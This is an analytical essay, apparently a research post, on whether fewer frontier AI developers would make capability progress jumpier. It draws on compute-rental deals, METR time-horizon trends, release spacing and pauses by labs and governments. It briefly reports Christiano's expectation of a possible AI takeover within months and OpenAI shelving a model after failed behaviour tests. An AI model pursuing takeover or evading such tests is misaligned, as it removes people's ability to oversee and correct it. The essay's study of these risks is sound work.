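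xAI went in the other direction. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. In May it rented the whole of its first large data centre, and part of the second, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI also lists a deal with Google worth $920 million a month from October and one with a smaller developer, Reflection AI, worth $150 million a month. Together these come to about $28 billion a year. By November, SpaceX made more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Musk had warned that this might be more profitable than developing new AI.

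SpaceXAI is still developing models. It released its flagship Grok 4.6 in August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), and SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool and now develops models with SpaceXAI. In mid-2026 SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100s for its own use, more than at the end of 2025. The Google deal would take away about 280,000 of these, although SpaceX was also building more. SpaceXAI has therefore only partly retreated from model development, but it could leave entirely if renting out chips became more profitable.

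Amazon and Microsoft made a similar choice earlier. Both train their own models, but in the summer of 2026 they ranked 13th and last among the Arena's 26 developers. They take part in frontier AI mainly by investing in other developers and supplying them with data centres. Amazon does this mostly with Anthropic, and Microsoft mostly with OpenAI.

China has the largest group of challengers. Five of the ten highest-ranked developers on the Arena were Chinese: Alibaba, Moonshot, Baidu, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi. DeepSeek was 11th and ByteDance 12th. Alibaba and Tencent both invest in Moonshot, but all these developers train their own models. Z.ai and another developer, MiniMax, raised money by selling shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

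Mergers have so far removed few developers. The Canadian company Cohere absorbed Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, which reduced the number of developers by one, but neither company was near the frontier. SpaceX's purchase of xAI gave xAI a richer owner without reducing the number.

The newcomers are well funded but have not reached the frontier. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first production model in July 2026. The model ranked 53rd on the Arena, and the company ranked 16th among developers. Safe Superintelligence, whose founder Ilya Sutskever is also a former OpenAI executive, has raised over $1 billion but was not on the Arena's list that summer. Reflection AI was not on the list either, although its deal with SpaceX alone costs it $1.8 billion a year.

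### How forecasts of a shakeout have fared

Several people predicted in 2025 that rising costs would leave only a few developers. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argued that frontier models needed so much computing power that most organisations were effectively shut out, and cited warnings about a winner-takes-all market. That November, Axios thought that start-ups with famous founders would struggle to compete with companies like Google and OpenAI, and suggested that the larger companies might buy the promising ones.

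A year later, this was about half right. Costs have kept the new start-ups away from the top of the rankings, but they haven't driven out the companies already there or stopped Chinese developers from following closely. By April 2026 many investors were betting on several winners, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). One who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic was more worried that a single company would come to dominate.

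The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI's near future, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. It also projected that the leading companies would use a larger share of that stock, with the largest two or three using 15 to 20% each.

This forecast is on track. A tenfold rise in under three years is about 2.25-fold a year, which implies about 18 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that makers had sold about 20 million by then. OpenAI's share, at 10 to 15%, was already close to the forecast range, and Anthropic's was rising. But the forecast could come true without any developer dropping out, since three companies with 20% each would still leave 40% for the rest of the world.

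The half of the prediction that has not come true still could. In 2023 and 2024 a developer that fell behind could catch up by spending a few hundred million dollars, whereas Meta's return took a gigawatt-scale data centre and a hiring spree that cost many billions. If costs keep tripling or quadrupling every year, even some of the five may eventually decide that renting out chips pays better than developing models.

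### Which counts bear on the claim

The claim about smooth progress depends on how many developers are likely to find the next improvement. Most of the OECD's 47 are not, so the rise from 9 to 47 is little evidence of whether the frontier will move smoothly. The history of first place is not much better evidence, because it would omit a developer that stayed a month behind the leader for years. The most relevant group is probably the five big American developers and the handful of Chinese companies that follow within months. This group did not shrink between 2024 and late 2026, though some of its members now spend far more than others.

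Spending on frontier AI has changed much more than the number of developers. In 2021 Christiano thought language modelling was at least a thousand times smaller than semiconductors. Anthropic alone now spends nearly $10 billion on computing every three months. If smooth progress depends on total effort rather than the number of companies, progress in frontier AI should be much smoother now than it was in 2021.

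If SpaceXAI had stopped developing models at the end of 2025 and rented all its chips to Anthropic, the number of big American developers would have fallen from five to four, and the effective number from 4.5 to 3.8. But the total computing power would have stayed the same.

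## Frontier AI: would fewer developers make jumps larger?

If two of the five big American developers stopped training models, progress at the frontier could become less smooth, partly because the remaining three would pursue fewer independent ideas. Every laboratory has researchers with ideas that other laboratories have rejected or never had, and it would take longer for anyone to try some of those ideas. In the worked model, going from five independent developers to three lengthens the average wait by two-thirds if the remaining developers search no faster, and the possible size of a newcomer's jump grows in proportion.

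The survivors might also have less to copy. METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies that hide their methods each build up a private stock of discoveries, and in the worked model two such developers would jump 2.5 years ahead by merging. Rivals in AI are months apart, so the real effect would be much smaller, but progress could still jump when developers merge. However, companies keep secrets because they have rivals, so secrecy need not increase as rivals disappear.

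Developers can also hold back strong models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A company with close rivals loses customers each month it waits, but one without them could keep a model to itself for a year and then release a year's progress all at once.

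Agreements to slow down are probably easier to reach among three companies than among ten. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. With fewer rivals, that pressure weakens and pauses may get longer. If a pause stops the training of new models while research continues, improvements accumulate unused until training resumes.

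There is also a case that fewer developers would not make jumps larger. Each of the leading companies now spends far more than the whole field did in 2021, and a company that spends billions can run many teams on different ideas. When a developer closes, its staff take what they know to the remaining companies or to start-ups of their own. Followers also limit how long a leader can hold back its discoveries. Open-weight models are about half a year behind, so they would overtake the last product of a leader that released nothing for a year. AI systems that do research could also expand the search for new ideas without adding developers. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding-agent work OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month.

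### What outsiders would see

The public sees progress only when a developer releases a model, so the spacing of releases affects how jumpy the frontier looks, even if nothing changes inside the laboratories.

METR's measure of ability makes this easy to calculate. A model's time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled human needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose that N equally matched developers all improve at this rate, and that each releases a model every six months, taking turns at equal intervals. A new model then comes out every 6 ÷ N months and beats the one before by

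step = 2^(6 ÷ (3.6 × N)) − 1

| Developers | Months between releases | Step at each release | A 10-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 21% | 12.1 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 47% | 14.7 hours |
| 2 | 3 | 78% | 17.8 hours |
| 1 | 6 | 217% | 31.7 hours |

In every row, the horizon grows about tenfold over a year and progress inside the laboratories is equally smooth. The formula for jumps in years gives zero throughout, because each model is exactly as good as the trend predicts. The difference between rows matters to people who have to respond to new models. With six developers, a company that defends its network against AI-written attacks can test its defences on a model 21% weaker than the next one, but with only one developer, the next model has three times the horizon of anything the company has seen.

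The size of the steps depends on how often models are released, not directly on how many companies release them. A sole developer that released a model every six weeks would produce steps of about 30%, smaller than those of three rivals on a six-month cycle. Google has lately moved toward smaller, more frequent steps. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, Google has been releasing models faster and faster, and its Gemini 4 Neon of 18 November was only a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier. But Google has rivals to worry about. A sole developer might release as often, out of habit or for the revenue, or it might not. If it didn't, outsiders would have no second supplier to turn to, whereas chip buyers had one when Intel was late.

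Developers that trail the leaders don't make progress at the frontier smoother. Suppose there are three developers and the third is three months behind the other two. Its model is worse than the one released two months earlier, so the frontier moves by 47% at one release and then by 116% four months later. By the same reasoning, open-weight developers who are six months behind never move the frontier, however many there are.

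### The smoothness record

Several leading developers seem closely matched. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Epoch AI's index ranked GPT-6 Astra above Opus 5.5, with a 72% chance of being more capable. The next day Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored nine points above Argon but was available only to selected customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November it was first, so Google had led for less than three weeks. Globaia, a website that charts the race, now asks whether any laboratory can keep the lead for more than a few weeks.

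Margins on an index are hard to convert into years of progress. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI has equal units, so a score alone can't show whether a model was a big leap or a small one. For example, Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 63 points in August, but its successor led with 58 in October because Artificial Analysis had introduced harder tests. The same change widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12.

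Epoch AI's index is better for comparisons over time because it puts old and new models on one scale. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Fable 5.2, or about 14 points a year. Fable beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, by 5 points, which is about four months of progress at that average pace. Subtracting the time since Astra's release, which was at least two weeks, leaves a jump of less than four months. The jump is smaller still at the faster pace of recent years. Epoch AI found the score higher than the trend before Astra predicted, but cautioned that it was a single data point.

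METR's time horizons go back further, to early 2019. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The curve has since steepened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The November 2026 figure works out at about 110 days. The number of leading developers hardly changed in the last two of those years, so it can't explain the faster progress.

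Greenblatt had thought a substantial jump was possible in 2025 because developers were training their models on far more tasks with checkable answers. He had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by that summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and he concluded that the year had brought no very large jumps. If GPT-5 had reached 8 hours, it would have been about 1.8 doublings above its actual result, or eight months ahead at that year's pace. Most of the jumps AI Impacts collected were at least fifteen times as large as that.

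The clearest departure from the trend came a few months later. According to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, the best horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12 in ten weeks, and Cotra, a METR researcher, had to revise forecasts she had made a month before. That increase is 1.26 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, the average from 2019 to 2025, it equals nearly nine months of progress, and subtracting the ten weeks that passed leaves a jump of about six and a half months. At the 2025 pace, the jump is a little over three months.

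Both figures may be mostly noise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the starting model, Claude Opus 4.5, a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so the true step may have been anywhere from small to very large. The trend is much more certain than any single step. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long humans take. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

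The scale is also uneven. William Fithian reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Small improvements could look like big steps while models were below 30 minutes, and steps of the same size since then have required more improvement.

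Benchmarks might also overstate how well AI does the work developers want it for. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If useful work is the right metric for Christiano's claim, progress has been slower than the famous charts suggest, though these figures cover too short a time to show whether it has been smoother.

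Google DeepMind has also reported on its internal progress, and its account supports the view that progress is steady behind the releases. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, and AI had not noticeably sped up the company's research even though it wrote most of the code. The one exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, the kind of extra effort Christiano would have expected to explain it.

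A laboratory has an interest in describing its own progress as steady because that sounds reassuring, but evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress there has been less steady. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions METR's finding that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at the company. If one of two equal rivals moved twice as fast as the other, after six months it would be six months ahead, with a time horizon three times as long. No gap that large has appeared among the models on sale, though one might exist among unreleased models. The LessWrong user dprkay replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and suspected a substantial jump with Mythos, the company's largest model family, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a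 jump combined with a steeper slope fitted the points well. Too much of the evidence is redacted for outsiders to determine whether progress there jumped or sped up.

Progress can be both smooth and fast. Christiano gave a series of talks in November 2026, and according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow three- to tenfold over that period without any jump.

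### How fast rivals copied reasoning models

The biggest break in the trend since 2023 came with reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four records of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. For Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, two straight lines predicted the later part best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on any single measure.

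OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of these reasoning models, in September 2024 and did not publish its training method. Competitors followed within months. DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November, and Google released an experimental one in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the finished model, R1, with a description of its training. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and by early April METR had measured both R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

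OpenAI was alone for about ten weeks, and a rival had caught up within about four months. Part of the reason may be that the rivals were already working on the same idea. They also knew that it worked, and similar knowledge greatly helped the academics who rebuilt AlphaFold 2's abilities within months. Copying spread the steeper trend to everybody but did not make the first step smaller, and the frontier has moved along that trend since.

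The dates also give a rough idea of what fewer developers would have changed. Without DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers, Google's December model would have been the first imitation, three months after o1. Without Google as well, OpenAI would have been alone until February, about five months after o1. An extra two or three months matters more as progress speeds up. A four-month lead meant a horizon about 60% longer at the 2024 doubling time, but means one more than twice as long at the 2026 rate.

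### How alike the bets are

The speed of that copying also suggests that the leading companies' methods are similar. Epoch AI's researchers noted that, within a few months, developers across the industry let models spend more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Programming and mathematics suit this training especially well because a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right. These are also the areas where progress sped up.

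The developers seem to share a weakness on tasks the recipe doesn't cover. The fourth record in Epoch AI's study came from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, possibly because nobody had been training for anything like it, though the comparison uses only about a year of earlier data. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and according to Newsroom America, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because nobody can grade the answers quickly and automatically.

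This looks like the blind spot in the worked model. If the leading companies' bets are as alike as those in the model's table, losing two of the five would hardly lengthen the wait for an idea outside the recipe, because the wait is already long. Even with all the current developers competing, one that discovered how to train good judgement could make a large jump today. If reasoning models are any guide, the others would match it within months, but people would still have to deal with the full initial jump.

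Small laboratories do try other designs. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer. Most language models pass text through many different layers, while a looped one passes it through the same layers several times, so it needs fewer of them. The model scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, far below the leaders, as Christiano would expect of a new method that the field anticipates. But the company built it to be small and efficient, so its score is weak evidence of how well a large looped model could perform. It is also still a transformer, the basic design that every leading company uses, while Yudkowsky is worried about something much stranger.

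### What happens when one developer pauses

In the release example, a developer that skips a turn lengthens the gap before the next model. With six developers, the next step grows from 21% to 47%, and with three it grows from 47% to 116%. If a sole developer skips a turn, the next model comes after a year and is a tenfold improvement.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in tests of whether it behaves as intended. Over the next six weeks Google and then Anthropic advanced the frontier, and when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it came second. Few customers can have noticed a gap. This is only one episode, but it largely fits the example with several matched developers.

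Governments can cause a gap too. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. One government could stop two separate companies, much as a failure at ASML would hold up every leading chip maker. At the current pace, time horizons grow about 13% in twenty days, so even this left no large backlog.

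Anthropic's own delay differs because it affects training. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly understated the effect. The effect is presumably small mainly because researchers will keep finding improvements and will use them all when the run begins in January. At METR's rate, six weeks of progress amounts to about 30%, which is the most that could accumulate.

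Lifland found waiting periods more promising. During these, a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of 14 days nearly left him speechless.

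Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of a wait with the same takeoff model. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could bring. They point out that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one held back. For the same reason, a large backlog is unlikely.

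A rule that stopped training would be riskier in this respect. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies wait before using a new model internally but be allowed to keep training its successor, partly because a halt to training would create an "algorithmic overhang". If every developer stopped large training runs for a year while their researchers stayed as productive as before, the first model trained afterwards could have up to ten times the time horizon of its predecessor. In practice the backlog of unused improvements would be smaller, since researchers need large runs to learn which ideas work. The number of developers would not affect its size, because none of them could use the improvements in a large run before the halt ended.

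Lifland would rather pause the research itself and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. That would stop new ideas from accumulating, but factories would keep making chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the first developer to resume after a long pause would have far more capacity than anyone had before.
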